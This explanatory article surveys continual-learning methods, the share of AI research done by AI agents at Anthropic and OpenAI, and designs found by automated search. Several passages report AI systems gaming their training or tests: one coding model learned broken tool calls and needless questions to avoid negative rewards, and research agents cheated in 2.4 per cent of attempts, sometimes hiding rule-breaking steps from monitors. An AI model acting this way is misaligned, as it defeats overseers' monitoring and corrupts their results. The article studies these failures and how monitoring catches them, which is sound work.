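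How well the model retained an old fact depended on how the team taught the later ones. After ten more facts, its accuracy on the original was 44 to 48 per cent if the later lessons were varied and 8 to 9 per cent if they were repetitive, regardless of how it had learned the original. When a model trained on repeated statements failed every question about a fact, the sentence stating that fact still typically kept 69 per cent of the log-probability it had gained in training. A tester who only asks questions could therefore conclude that a model has lost knowledge it still partly stores.

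### Learning from the text at hand

Test-time training treats whatever the model is reading as training data. Tandon and colleagues start with a transformer whose attention covers only the last 8,000 tokens. The model predicts the next 1,000 tokens of the text one by one, and the program then adjusts some of its weights to reduce the errors before moving on:

Wᵢ = Wᵢ₋₁ − η ∇ℓᵢ(Wᵢ₋₁)

Here W is the set of weights that may change, ℓᵢ is the average loss on the i-th batch of 1,000 tokens, and η is the learning rate. A text of 128,000 tokens produces 128 updates. The program changes only feed-forward networks in the last quarter of the layers, and each of those layers has a second, fixed network that protects what the model learned in pretraining.

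The method also needs a different kind of pretraining. Ordinary pretraining chooses starting weights W₀ to minimise the sum of ℓᵢ(W₀), the losses of a model whose weights stay fixed. Tandon and colleagues instead minimised the sum of ℓᵢ(Wᵢ₋₁), the losses of a model whose weights are updated as it reads. In a toy network without attention, updates during use barely helped when the starting weights came from ordinary pretraining, but with weights pretrained for updating, the network did almost as well as one with full attention. So a builder who tried the idea on an existing model could easily have dismissed it.

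With 3 billion parameters, the model had a lower loss than a full-attention model at every length up to 128,000 tokens, and it processed the longest texts 2.7 times as fast. But it recalled details poorly, retrieving a pass-key hidden in 128,000 tokens 6 per cent of the time, against 99 per cent for full attention. About 6 per cent of a text that long fits in the model's 8,000-token window, and its scores on shorter texts also closely match the share that fits. The changing weights therefore seem to have stored almost none of the keys.

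Much of the builders' existing knowledge was useful here. The team took its model settings from GPT-3 and Mamba, followed Chinchilla in deciding how much data to use, and can run the updates on standard training software. But pretraining requires gradients of gradients, which the usual fast attention program doesn't support. At 8,000 tokens, pretraining took 3.4 times as long as with full attention.

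These changes to the weights are temporary, because the model returns to W₀ for each new text. In *Nested Learning* (2025), Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues at Google propose giving a model memories that last for different lengths of time. They compare current language models to people with anterograde amnesia, who remember their distant past and the present moment but can't form new long-term memories. In their design, Hope, a chain of networks that update at different intervals replaces each feed-forward network. If three networks updated every 500, 5,000 and 50,000 tokens, a 100,000-token text would update the fastest 200 times and the slowest twice. Knowledge lost from the fastest network may remain in a slower one, and training can pass it back through the fastest network's starting weights.

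To test this, Behrouz and colleagues converted Llama 3 models, reusing their pretrained weights, and trained them on another 15 billion tokens. On three tests of learning to sort texts into a growing number of categories, Hope was more accurate than a Llama model given the same extra training that learned only from examples in its context. Sorting short texts is a narrow test of continual learning. Hope was much worse than a transformer at finding one of several hidden items in 16,000 tokens, scoring 14.8 against 61.4. A version of Hope that kept full attention scored 60.8, so the new memory works better alongside attention than in place of it.

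### Writing knowledge that lasts

Other methods try to make permanent changes without damaging the rest of the model. Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues (2025), in *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning*, limit the damage by changing very few weights. The team, mostly at Meta, replaced one feed-forward network in a 1.3-billion-parameter model with a memory of a million slots, of which each token uses at most 128. When a new fact arrives, the program gives each slot the score

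(share of the fact's look-ups that use the slot) × log[(B + 1) / (b + 1)]

where B is a set of 1,000 batches of ordinary text and b is how many of them use the slot. A slot that appears in all 1,000 scores zero, however often the new fact uses it, because log 1 = 0. The program then trains only the 500 highest-scoring slots, which are those most specific to the fact.

After a model learned 1,000 facts in sequence through updates to its memory layer, its score on a separate test of general knowledge fell by 11 per cent. The score fell by 89 per cent with full fine-tuning and by 71 per cent with low-rank adapters, which add small trainable matrices to a frozen model. A standard part of the training recipe also carried over poorly. Lin and colleagues began with AdamW, a common optimiser, but found that plain gradient descent reduced forgetting further in the memory layer. Plain gradient descent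 brought no similar benefit to the other two methods. *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2026) adds memory layers to models that are already pretrained, and also reports minimal forgetting.

A model can also write its own training material. In SEAL, a method from MIT, the model reads a passage and writes a "self-edit", such as a list of the passage's implications. SEAL fine-tunes the model on this material and tests it with questions about the passage, without showing it the passage. It then trains the model to write more self-edits like those that led to the best answers. *Self-Adapting Language Models* (Zweiger, Pari and colleagues, 2025) reports that the model answered 33.5 per cent of questions correctly after fine-tuning on the passage alone, 39.7 per cent with self-edits written before this training and 47.0 per cent with self-edits written after it. Using material written by GPT-4.1,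 a much larger model, gave 46.3 per cent.

On visual puzzles, trained self-edits succeeded 72.5 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for untrained ones. However, the test had only eight puzzles, chosen because the model could solve them with the right training. Reinforcement learning methods from reasoning models transferred imperfectly. GRPO and PPO were unstable, so the team fine-tuned the model on the self-edits that had helped. Each self-edit took 30 to 45 seconds to evaluate. When the team applied several in sequence, accuracy on earlier passages gradually declined.

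An updated model is no longer the file that people tested, and the newest of these methods addresses that problem. Developers often round a model's weights to 4-bit codes before release. If one code stands for every value between 0.35 and 0.45 and normally decodes to 0.40, a program can move the weight to 0.43 and rounding will still give the same code. *In-Cell Learning* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) uses the space within these ranges to store new knowledge, as a separate file that the operator can later subtract. In two runs with an 8-billion-parameter model, the team taught six tasks in sequence and replayed old material throughout. The model kept at least 92.8 per cent of what it had first learned on every earlier task. But its score on each new task fell from 0.761 for the first to 0.376 for the last in one run, and from 0.818 to 0.447 in the other. The space within the ranges also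 fills up, so the team issued a new rounded file after every second task.

### Do weights need to change in use?

Some researchers consider continual learning the missing step towards much more capable AI. Demis Hassabis has named it among the breakthroughs that may still be needed. Behrouz and colleagues argue that current models can't acquire lasting abilities beyond what fits in their context. Zweiger and colleagues cite a projection that developers will have used all public human text by 2028. Zweiger's team expects progress after that to depend on models that can generate their own useful training material, and also wants agents to learn from long interactions without repeated supervision.

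The opposing position is that long contexts, memory files and frequent retraining can do the same job. *Learning on the Job* and Cursor's retraining apply this approach, though neither depends on the stronger claim that weights should never change in use. The position has good support for individual facts. O'Neill's model used a fact much more reliably when the fact was in the prompt, and full attention recalled details that test-time training lost. Notes are also easy to inspect and delete.

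*When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) compared eight methods on the same 8-billion-parameter model and found that notes and prompts were insufficient in most settings. In one experiment, the model learned to use tools, then to answer financial questions, then to answer biology questions. A method that rewrites the prompt raised the financial score by almost 40 per cent, but nearly all of that gain disappeared during the biology stage. A method that changes the weights while keeping the model close to its previous version left all three scores at or above their starting levels. When the task was to replace outdated facts from Wikipedia, reinforcement learning adapted best, but it was sensitive to noisy rewards.

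This is weaker evidence against notes than it may seem, because the prompt method was limited to one evolving prompt across all three subjects. An operator could store a prompt for each subject and select the right one. In web application tasks, where the agent's earlier actions changed what it faced next, a written playbook and fine-tuning both improved on the original model.

The experiment also updated the weights between stages, which a developer could do by retraining on a schedule, so it supports learning in weights more than learning in use. The best case for learning in use is a skill that belongs to one person or company and is too complex to write down, since a shared model can't adopt every user's conflicting habits. There is still little direct evidence for this. *CLaaS* (Fallah, Naihin and colleagues, 2026) found that agents trained on their own experience during deployment forgot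 less and transferred better to later situations than agents using in-context learning, but it tested only one adversarial task.

### Practices that assume a fixed model

If a model's weights change in use, builders will lose some of their methods for learning about it. The table compares this with frequent retraining of a shared model, which is much less disruptive.

| Practice | Shared model, retrained often | Separate weights that change in use |
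|---|---|---|
| Testing one version before release | Needs repeating for each version | Fails as a check on later copies |
| A system card for that version | Needs updating | Fails as a full description; partly repairable |
| Reproducible bug reports | Work if the developer keeps every version | Repairable with saved weights or complete histories |
| One copy serving many users | Still works | Repairable if the changed part is small |
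| Return to an earlier version | Still works with saved versions | Repairable, but loses later learning |

Repeated testing is already demanding when a developer retrains often. A new version every five hours means about 33 versions a week, each of which can have new faults. According to daily.dev, Composer learned to make broken tool calls to avoid negative rewards and to put off edits by asking unnecessary questions. If each customer's copy had its own weights, one copy could learn similar behavior long after the developer had finished testing.

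Developers could instead test the learning process by putting many copies of the model through simulated histories and examining the results. If 300 randomly chosen histories produced no serious failure, developers could be 95 per cent confident that fewer than about 1 per cent of such histories would. That still allows almost 10,000 failures among a million users, and real users may differ from simulated ones. Developers would also have to decide whether to reset the model after each question, since testing could change the weights.

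A system card, the document in which a developer reports a model's tests and known risks, could still describe the starting weights, the learning rule and any limits on how far the weights may move, but not every copy's behaviour. Liu and colleagues limit in advance how far each weight can move and can always recover the released file, but they explicitly do not claim that the released model's test results apply to the updated model. In one series of updates, their model's score on a common-sense test fell by 13.7 points.

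To reproduce a bug, an engineer needs the weights that produced it as well as the input. This is fairly easy with test-time training, because the same starting weights and text should lead to nearly the same result. When learning persists between conversations, the developer has to save the weights regularly or keep everything the model learned from, which may include private data.

The difficulty of serving a separately updated model to each user depends mainly on how much data must be stored per user. One copy of a model can process many users' requests together because the requests all use the same weights. A separate full copy of the largest K2 model would take about 750 GB per user at two bytes per parameter. Lin and colleagues' method changes 500 slots of 1,024 numbers for each batch, or about 1 MB, although the total grows as the model learns more. A server could store each user's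 changes separately and share the remaining weights.

An operator can return to an earlier version by restoring saved weights, but this also discards everything useful the model has learned since. Removing only one bad lesson is harder because later updates started from weights that the lesson had already changed. Subtracting its update therefore doesn't produce the model that would have existed without it.

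## Laboratories where AI systems do much of the research

If a model's weights change after release, its builders may soon know less about each copy than they did at launch. They may also know less at launch, because AI systems now do much of the work of building new models at Anthropic and OpenAI. Both companies have published figures on this, and outside researchers have checked some of the evidence.

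### What Anthropic's figures count

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude, the company's family of models, wrote more than 80 per cent of the code merged into the company's codebase in May 2026. Before February 2025, when Anthropic released its coding agent as a preview, the share was in the low single digits. The figure covers production code that Anthropic can trace to Claude, and it may be slightly too low because the tracing has gaps and other automatic tools produced some of the remaining lines. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it measures the amount of code, not its quality.

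Code is only part of research, so in September 2026 the company published an index of how much of its AI research and development Claude does. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) explains the method. Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July and sorted them into 542 categories at several levels of detail. Claude then investigated how staff carried out the tasks, and a separate Claude model rated the AI's part on a scale devised by Epoch AI, a research group. The scale runs from AL0, for no AI involvement, to AL5, for full autonomy. The table combines the definitions and results given by Raj, in *AI is now building AI*, and by Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*

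| Level | What the AI does | What the person does | Share of Anthropic's AI R&D, August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL3, "collaborates" | Large parts of the task | Directs closely | More than 64% |
| AL4, "leads" | Most of the task, from a high-level prompt | Supervises | 26% |
| AL5, fully autonomous | Finds the problem, then develops, tests and deploys a solution | Nothing | None |

So Claude can "lead" a task that a person chose, described and supervised. The share at AL4 was below 1 per cent in February, so the rise looks abrupt, but this kind of index exaggerates steady progress. If many tasks sit just below the line between two levels, a modest improvement in the model moves them all across it at once. Claude models also assigned the ratings, and might misjudge their own contribution in the same direction across many tasks.

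### What people still decide

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced in September that the company had reached its goal of an automated "research intern". OpenAI uses this term for a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, the company's research organisation was running 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday.

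The agents still needed a lot of steering. Over the previous six months, people had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. An AI classifier decided which tasks had succeeded, and OpenAI left out those with an unclear outcome. People at the company still choose what to research and which ideas and findings to follow up, and they decide whether to scale up, halt or release a system. Very little of what the agents wrote was high-level planning.

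Anthropic gives its people much the same role of choosing problems, deciding which results to trust and recognising dead ends. To test whether Claude is catching up, its researchers found 129 moments in real work sessions where a person had taken a detour, and gave various models only the work up to that point. A separate Claude, which could see how the session turned out, judged whether the model or the person had the better next step. Claude Opus 4.5 won 51 per cent of the comparisons in November 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview won 64 per cent in April 2026. But Anthropic had picked moments when the person chose badly. In another 127 cases, where the person's next move was strong, the models' suggestions won only about 20 per cent of the time.

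### METR's estimate of the speed-up

The evaluation group METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff. It concluded that by October 2026 the company was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true factor were 1.3 or 3. In findings quoted by thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR attributes most of the acceleration to AI, mainly through assistance to researchers rather than fully autonomous work. Rodriguez reports in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that METR's best guess for AI's share was about 80 per cent.

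Outsiders can't check that share. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He also said it was hard to tell exactly how much AI was speeding up the research.

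Staff who used Anthropic's most capable internal model estimated that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* Such estimates are unreliable. In a review of an earlier Anthropic report, METR (2026) had found that a staff survey gave little evidence about risk, partly because of its small sample and the way it framed the questions. But a large gain for individuals could also be consistent with a much smaller gain for the company. If AI speeds up a share p of the work by a factor s and leaves the rest unchanged, the overall speed-up is

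1 / (1 − p + p/s)

Anthropic cites Amdahl's law, which describes how much a whole process speeds up when only part of it gets faster. If AI does about 55 per cent of the work 12 times faster, the whole process doubles in speed, and the other 45 per cent then takes up 91 per cent of the time. The real process is less tidy, since researchers also wait for chips to run experiments, but the example shows how automation can leave builders spending nearly all their time on whatever AI can't yet speed up.

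Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at the point where AI doubles the pace of progress. In a filing of 10 November, the company said it had met this threshold, a decision it based on expected future models and its overall rate of progress. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, notes that a document dated the day before had placed the company's newest released model below the threshold, though with some uncertainty.

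### Two research questions without a score

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested agents on work that no program can grade. They took the central questions of two unpublished papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. For each question, an agent based on Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of credit for running the model, separate credit for chips, and access to the web. The researchers then graded the agents' papers, acting as conference reviewers. They had already spent months on the same questions, and their findings weren't online for the agents to look up.

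The agents did all the engineering without help, but the researchers gave the agents' two papers overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. The agents had initially proposed directions close to the researchers' own, but dropped them after tests on small, hand-picked or synthetic datasets. Both agents gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and finished with more than half of their model credit unspent. AI reviewers had repeatedly told them that the papers weren't good enough and had raised many of the objections that the researchers later made. The agents responded by adding caveats instead of redesigning the experiments.

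Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written the work and may have preferred their own approach. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the tests with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own software and saw nearly all the same failures, so the choice of model and software probably doesn't explain them. Both companies have since released stronger models. For mid-2026 systems, though, the test supports the laboratories' own account of the division of labour, because the agents could run experiments but couldn't tell when the results had answered the question.

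### Ten alignment failures with a score

Agents do much better when people have already defined success. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) describes agents that train other models to avoid specific faults, such as deception, giving in to a user's false beliefs, or obeying instructions hidden in a document. For each fault, five agents based on Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method, tried it on a small model for about half an hour and posted the result for the others to build on.

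For each benchmark b, the score was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

closed(b) = (score − baseline) / (1 − baseline)

If the untrained model scores 0.6 and the trained one 0.8, the method has closed half the gap. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of the share of the gap closed over three to five benchmarks. A method that closes 90 per cent of the gap on two benchmarks and none on a third has an ordinary average of 60 per cent but a geometric mean of zero, so the agents couldn't succeed by ignoring the hardest test. An automatic check also disqualified methods that significantly harmed the model's general abilities.

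The leading method for each of the ten faults also improved results on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The selected methods kept working on models up to 4.7 times as large. That result depended on which tests people chose, because when the agents had only one benchmark to improve, their gains didn't generalise.

Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 experienced safety researchers, covering seven of the faults. For all seven, the agents' best method beat the best human idea, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. Chen and colleagues decline to treat this as a direct comparison, because each researcher spent up to eight hours on an idea without seeing any results or having a chance to improve it. The agents' figure is also the best of roughly 150 noisy scores. If 150 methods were equally good and their scores differed only by independent random error, the highest score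 would typically be about 2.6 standard deviations above the true value. Chen and colleagues see a division of labour in which people choose or build the tests, agents find promising methods, and people refine them.

In another comparison, starting the agents from a researcher's idea didn't improve their results. Chen and colleagues suggest that current agents may not need guidance from experienced researchers. This applies to the search for a method, since people had still chosen the faults, the benchmarks and the rules. Every run also began with a survey of published research, most of it done by people.

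Much alignment research has no such benchmarks. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that many of its tasks are vague and hard to supervise, so automated work on them could contain systematic errors that both people and agents miss. A laboratory could then be confident that a new system was safe when it wasn't, even if no agent had tried to deceive anyone.

### Does directing the work keep knowledge alive?

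Builders who delegate may learn faster in some respects. At OpenAI, the number of experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August 2026, although the company's computing power had also grown. Each experiment lets a researcher test a prediction, which is how people develop judgment about what will work. The K2 Team halved the number of tokens per training step based on thin evidence from three small networks. A team with agents to run more of these trials could check such choices properly and learn more about how they depend on scale. The benefit depends on whether the researcher studies the results or just accepts the agent's recommendation.

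Practical engineering knowledge is more at risk of being lost. One Anthropic employee said in *When AI builds itself* that they had not written any code for about five months. Another described days when everything breaks and "I realize I have no idea what I've been up to anymore". These are two people's impressions and don't measure a loss of skill, but they suggest that a loss would show when the automation fails, because an engineer may not need the details until then.

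The best experimental evidence concerns people learning something new. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin asked 52 mostly junior programmers to complete tasks with an unfamiliar Python library. They gave a random half an AI assistant, then tested everyone's understanding without it. The assisted group averaged 50 per cent on the quiz and the others averaged 67 per cent. The gap was largest on questions about debugging. The assisted group finished slightly sooner, but the difference could have been chance. Those who asked the assistant for explanations tended to score better than those who had it do the work.

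A short experiment with one library can't show whether experts forget what they know. Its results may still apply to frontier builders when a successor system uses a new method, because they would then be learners too. A researcher who understands attention from years of practice could delegate the first work on a different architecture to an agent and never come to understand it as well. The experiment suggests that this is a risk, and that asking the agent to explain its work would reduce it.

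Delegation could also affect how builders acquire judgment. Anthropic says new staff usually start with tasks that someone else has specified, later design their own approach to a goal, and eventually choose the problems. Agents now do much of that early work. Builders also seem to learn less from each other. Attendance fell in 2026 at the office hours that several OpenAI teams held for colleagues with failing experiments, and one team stopped holding them. This saves time, but the people who used to answer the questions may hear less about which faults recur. Neither *When AI builds itself* nor *Research acceleration* includes a test of what staff can still do without AI, so the size of any loss is unknown.

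### How much people can review

An engineer who merges eight times as much code but spends the same hours reviewing it has an eighth of the time for each line. Anthropic reports that human review has already become a bottleneck, and an automated Claude reviewer now checks proposed changes before they merge. In a retrospective test, this reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on the company's chatbot site but missed the rest. If the reviewer and the model that wrote the code belong to the same family, they may also miss some of the same errors.

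Supervision of the agents works in a similar way. In August 2026, about 30,000 agents were at work at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. Raj reports that a monitoring system flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further review, and that about 50 of the most serious, or one in 2,000, reach a person. This may be a sensible use of reviewers' time if the monitor ranks the cases well, but they see only the part of the agents' work that the monitor selects.

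Chen and colleagues tried to keep their agents' research readable. Before training a model, each agent had to write a short paper explaining its method and reasons, and the system froze the text before any result came in, so the agent couldn't invent a justification afterwards. One monitor checked the code against the rules, and another checked that the paper described the code accurately. Even so, the agents produced 150 papers in at most 48 hours, and a person who spent half an hour on each would need 75 hours to read them. The monitoring was also necessary, because Chen and colleagues detected cheating in 2.4 per cent of 1,601 attempts, including some in which an agent concealed a step that broke the rules.

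Laboratories could slow the process to give people more time. Anthropic now waits 14 days before using a new frontier model for research that would make future models more capable. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants Congress to require 60 to 90 days, partly so that people can study a model before it helps build the next one. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that safety work is exempt and that Anthropic decides what counts as safety work. Whether builders understand a model better after the wait also depends on how they use the time.

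### Understanding the system or the process

A builder who understands a new system can explain why its parts work together and predict what will happen if somebody changes one. A builder who understands only the process that made it knows which tests the agents had to pass, how many methods they tried and how well the monitors caught cheating. This second builder can judge how far to trust the test results and may be very good at improving the process, but has much less basis for predicting how the system will behave outside the range of the tests.

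In Chen and colleagues' project, a researcher could have built the whole set-up, read none of the agents' papers and still reported accurately that a method reduced deception and worked on a larger model. That researcher wouldn't know what was in the training data, or whether the model had become more honest in general or had learned something narrower that happened to satisfy every test. Reading the winning paper would help, and so would removing parts of the method to see which mattered.

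Human builders have also often made changes without fully understanding why they worked. They adopted gated feed-forward networks because models with them scored better, and Stockfish's developers accept changes based on game results. But a person usually had the idea, wrote the change and knew what it was meant to do. When agents do this work instead, builders have to make a separate effort to learn what the change was.

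Knowledge of the process may carry over well to a successor. Fishtest's developers built it to test hand-written code, but it also worked for testing a neural network. A well-designed set of held-out tests could likewise remain useful after transformers are replaced. Like the scaling method, though, this knowledge is useful only once there is a system to test. To forecast how an untested successor will behave, a builder needs to understand why current systems behave as they do and whether the same reasoning applies to the new design. Builders who leave these explanations to their agents could still manage AI research very well but lose much of their advantage in forecasting.

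## What people understand of designs found by machines

Builders can study a design after a machine search finds it, much as they would study another laboratory's paper. The kind of understanding they reach determines how much of their advantage they regain.

### Four levels of understanding

People can read a design if they can say what each part of it calculates. They can reproduce its result if they build it in their own code and get the same gain. They can explain it if they know why it works and can say which parts it needs and what changing one would do. They can predict its performance if they can say in advance how well it will work in a larger model or under new conditions.

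These levels don't have to come in that order. OpenAI predicted GPT-4's loss from a fitted curve without an explanation of why loss follows such curves. Prediction matters most for judging successor systems because a successor is by definition a new condition.

### A one-line formula from 25,000 programs

*Primer* (So, Mańke and colleagues, 2021) describes an automated search for a transformer that needed less compute to train. The search worked on programs built from basic operations, such as adding, taking logarithms and multiplying matrices. It altered promising programs at random, trained the new versions on a fixed compute budget and kept those that predicted text best. It tried about 25,000 programs. The team gave the search a large head start by beginning with copies of the transformer, because 78 per cent of random programs as long as a transformer's broke down within five minutes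 of training.

The most useful discovery fits on one line. The 2017 feed-forward network sets negative numbers to zero, and Primer also squares the positive ones:

f(x) = max(0, x)²

Primer is a version of the transformer that an automated search at Google found. One of its two main changes sets negative activations to zero and squares positive ones, so −2 becomes 0 and 3 becomes 9. The other blends each token's queries, keys and values with those of the two tokens before it. Anyone who can program a transformer can read both changes and copy them. David So and colleagues put Primer into two other Google codebases without retuning it, and it still beat the ordinary transformer. With 500 million parameters, it matched the original design of T5, an older Google model, using 4.2 times less computation.

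The team also had a partial explanation. One kind of gated network calculates Ux ⊙ max(Vx, 0), where U and V are learned matrices. If U and V are the same, the result is exactly the squared function, so squaring may capture some of the benefit of gating without a second matrix. That would fit the retest at Tencent, where Zhao and colleagues compared squaring with a baseline that already had gating. They found a gain of only 0.5 points, which was not statistically significant after their correction. But So and colleagues had found squaring better than gating in their own tests, and the argument doesn't explain why gating helps.

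The compute savings from Primer, a Transformer design found by automated search, grew with the training budget, following a power law, in models of up to 1.9 billion parameters. But two of its changes were less reliable. The search made the feed-forward network 12 times as wide as the rest of the model, instead of the usual 4, which helped a lot at about 35 million parameters but less in larger models. It also moved one normalisation from before the feed-forward network to after it, which helped only in some cases. HybridNorm, which broke down at 3 billion parameters in Tencent's tests, uses much the same arrangement.

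The winning program included a line of code that multiplied some numbers by −1.12. People could read the line easily, but they had to run experiments to learn that it made no meaningful difference.

### Readable code in Google's data centres

AlphaEvolve, a system from Google DeepMind, replaces random changes with edits written by language models. An engineer supplies a working program, marks the parts that may change and writes a function that scores any version (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, *AlphaEvolve*, 2025). Gemini models then read earlier versions with their scores and propose edits. The system runs each edited program and uses the better ones in later prompts.

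One result was a rule for assigning jobs to machines in Google's data centres. Let c be the share of a machine's free processor capacity that a job needs, and m the share of its free memory. The machine's score is

−(c + m + c/m + m/c)

and the scheduler prefers the highest score. Suppose a job needs 2 processors and 8 GB of memory. A machine with 4 processors and 16 GB free scores −3, because c and m are both 0.5. A machine with 16 processors and 16 GB free scores −4.9, because c is only 0.125. The scheduler prefers the smaller machine, where the job uses both resources evenly. On the larger one, memory could run out while many processors stayed idle.

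An engineer can therefore explain what the rule does, but not why these four terms with equal weights beat every alternative the search tried. Novikov and colleagues tested the rule in a simulator on recent workloads that the search hadn't used, then introduced it across the company. It recovers 0.7 per cent of Google's computing resources on average, in line with the simulation. Because the search fitted the rule to Google's jobs and machines, a company with a different mix would need to test it again. The code performed better than a neural network trained with reinforcement learning, and the team chose it partly because engineers can understand and debug it more easily.

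AlphaEvolve also wrote a rule for dividing up the matrix multiplications used to train Gemini. It searched for the rule using half of the matrix shapes, and the rule was tested on the other half. The rule made the multiplications 23 per cent faster on average and cut Gemini's training time by 1 per cent. It changes how the chip divides up the work but not the mathematical operation, so engineers could use it safely without fully understanding why it was faster.

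AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than the method known since 1969. Anyone can verify by algebra that it works for every such pair of matrices. People can therefore predict the method's output perfectly even if they don't know why such a short method exists, but no comparable proof exists for how a language model will behave.

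Using AlphaEvolve well takes a different kind of knowledge. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) reports that experts who applied it to mathematics spent many months learning which constraints and rewards led it to valid solutions.

### Checking a claim of 105 new designs

ASI-Arch is a set of language-model agents that propose, program and test new forms of linear attention. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Architecture Discovery via Autonomous Evolution*, report that it ran 1,773 experiments and discovered 105 "state-of-the-art" designs, though the paper's tables support a more modest claim. *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* (2026) cites the paper under its earlier title, *AlphaGo Moment for Model Architecture Discovery*.

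The agents first tested designs with 20 million parameters, and 1,350 of them beat DeltaNet, an earlier, human-designed form of linear attention. The team retested about 150 with 340 million parameters, which produced the 105 designs. It then trained five with 1.3 billion parameters. The table gives their average accuracy in per cent.

| Design | Eight tests used in the search | Six new tests | All 14 |
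|---|---|---|---|
| DeltaNet (human) | 55.76 | 44.74 | 51.04 |
| Gated DeltaNet (human) | 55.09 | 44.28 | 50.46 |
| Mamba-2 (human) | 56.47 | 44.61 | 51.38 |
| FusionGatedFIRNet | 57.28 | 44.99 | 52.01 |
| HierGateNet | 56.59 | 45.40 | 51.79 |
| ContentSharpRouter | 56.44 | 45.19 | 51.61 |
| PathGateFusionNet | 56.62 | 44.63 | 51.48 |
| AdaMultiPathGateNet | 55.74 | 44.93 | 51.11 |

The best design beats DeltaNet by 0.97 points overall, but by 1.52 on the tests used in the search and only 0.25 on the new ones. This drop suggests that some of the advantage was specific to the tests that guided the search, though Xu and colleagues argue that the gains on new tests rule out overfitting. The table has only one score for each model. In repeated runs at Tencent, scores for one design of similar size had a standard deviation of 0.21 points on a different set of tests, so a gap of 0.25 could easily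 be chance.

The comparison also gave every model the same amount of text, not the same computing time. DeltaNet trained on 5,063 tokens per second and the five new designs on 3,426 to 4,168, so DeltaNet could have trained on 21 to 48 per cent more text in the time they took. The new designs needed at least 40 per cent more memory.

Xu and colleagues present the steady growth in successful designs as evidence that more computation reliably brings more discoveries. But if 6 per cent of the designs a search tries beat a fixed baseline, the number of successes will rise in a straight line whether or not the best design improves. *ASI-Evolve* (2026), which reports the same numbers of rounds and designs, makes the plainer claim that the 105 designs "surpassed the DeltaNet baseline".

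The team published the code, so people can read these designs and try to reproduce their scores. The strongest designs send information along several parallel paths and use learned gates to mix them. Much of this would look familiar to a specialist. The agents could consult a database drawn from about 100 human papers. A language model sorted the ideas in the 105 designs by origin, tracing 49 per cent to that database and classing only 6.6 per cent as original.

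The explanations are weaker because an analysis agent inferred which parts helped by comparing related designs, which is less reliable than removing one part at a time. The system also condensed its findings into rules and applied them to three other kinds of network with 340 million parameters. The average score rose by 2.05 points for GLA, a close relative of DeltaNet, but by only 0.35 for Mamba-2 and 0.14 for HGRN2.

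A newer search produced a design that is easier to explain. *Building AI Research Teams for Autonomous Discovery of Linear Attention Architectures* (2026) describes Context-First DeltaNet, the best of 63 candidates. Linear attention normally stores earlier text in a matrix, and this design adds a vector that contributes the same information to every query. When a token arrives, the layer corrects the vector first and then uses the matrix to fit the remaining error, much like subtracting an average before studying the differences. The design remained effective at about 1.3 billion parameters against stronger baselines, including Moonshot's KDA. A researcher who knows what the vector and matrix each do can suggest where the design might fail, such as on texts with little shared context, and test that guess.

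### From twelve layers to twenty-four

In March 2026 Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, set an agent to improve nanochat, his small open project for training language models. He called the method autoresearch. *Toward Generalist Autonomous Research via Hypothesis-Tree Refinement* (2026) describes the public version, in which the agent edits a single training file for a model of about 50 million parameters. The agent may change the network, the optimiser or the learning-rate schedule, but not the data preparation or the evaluation. Every trial gets the same training time.

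Karpathy ran the agent for about two days on a 12-layer model he had already tuned by hand. gu-log's *Agents Can Tune Neural Nets Now?* (2026) reports that the agent tried roughly 700 changes and found about 20 that lowered the validation loss. That count alone is weak evidence that the changes helped, because if all 700 had been useless and each had a 5 per cent chance of looking better by luck, about 35 would have appeared to lower the loss.

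The test on a larger model therefore matters most. According to gu-log's *AI agent started tuning hyperparameters on its own*, the gains added up and carried over to a model with 24 layers. Together, the changes cut the time needed to train a model to the level of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, from 2.02 to 1.80 hours (The Bitcoin Street Journal, 2026). This is good evidence that the 20 changes work as a bundle, though a few could still be useless. Doubling the number of layers is also a small increase compared with the scale-up to a frontier model.

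Some of the changes were easy to explain once the agent had found them. One added a missing scaling factor that affects how sharply attention focuses on a few tokens. Another added regularisation, which discourages overfitting, to weights that had none. An expert would recognise both as fixes for oversights.

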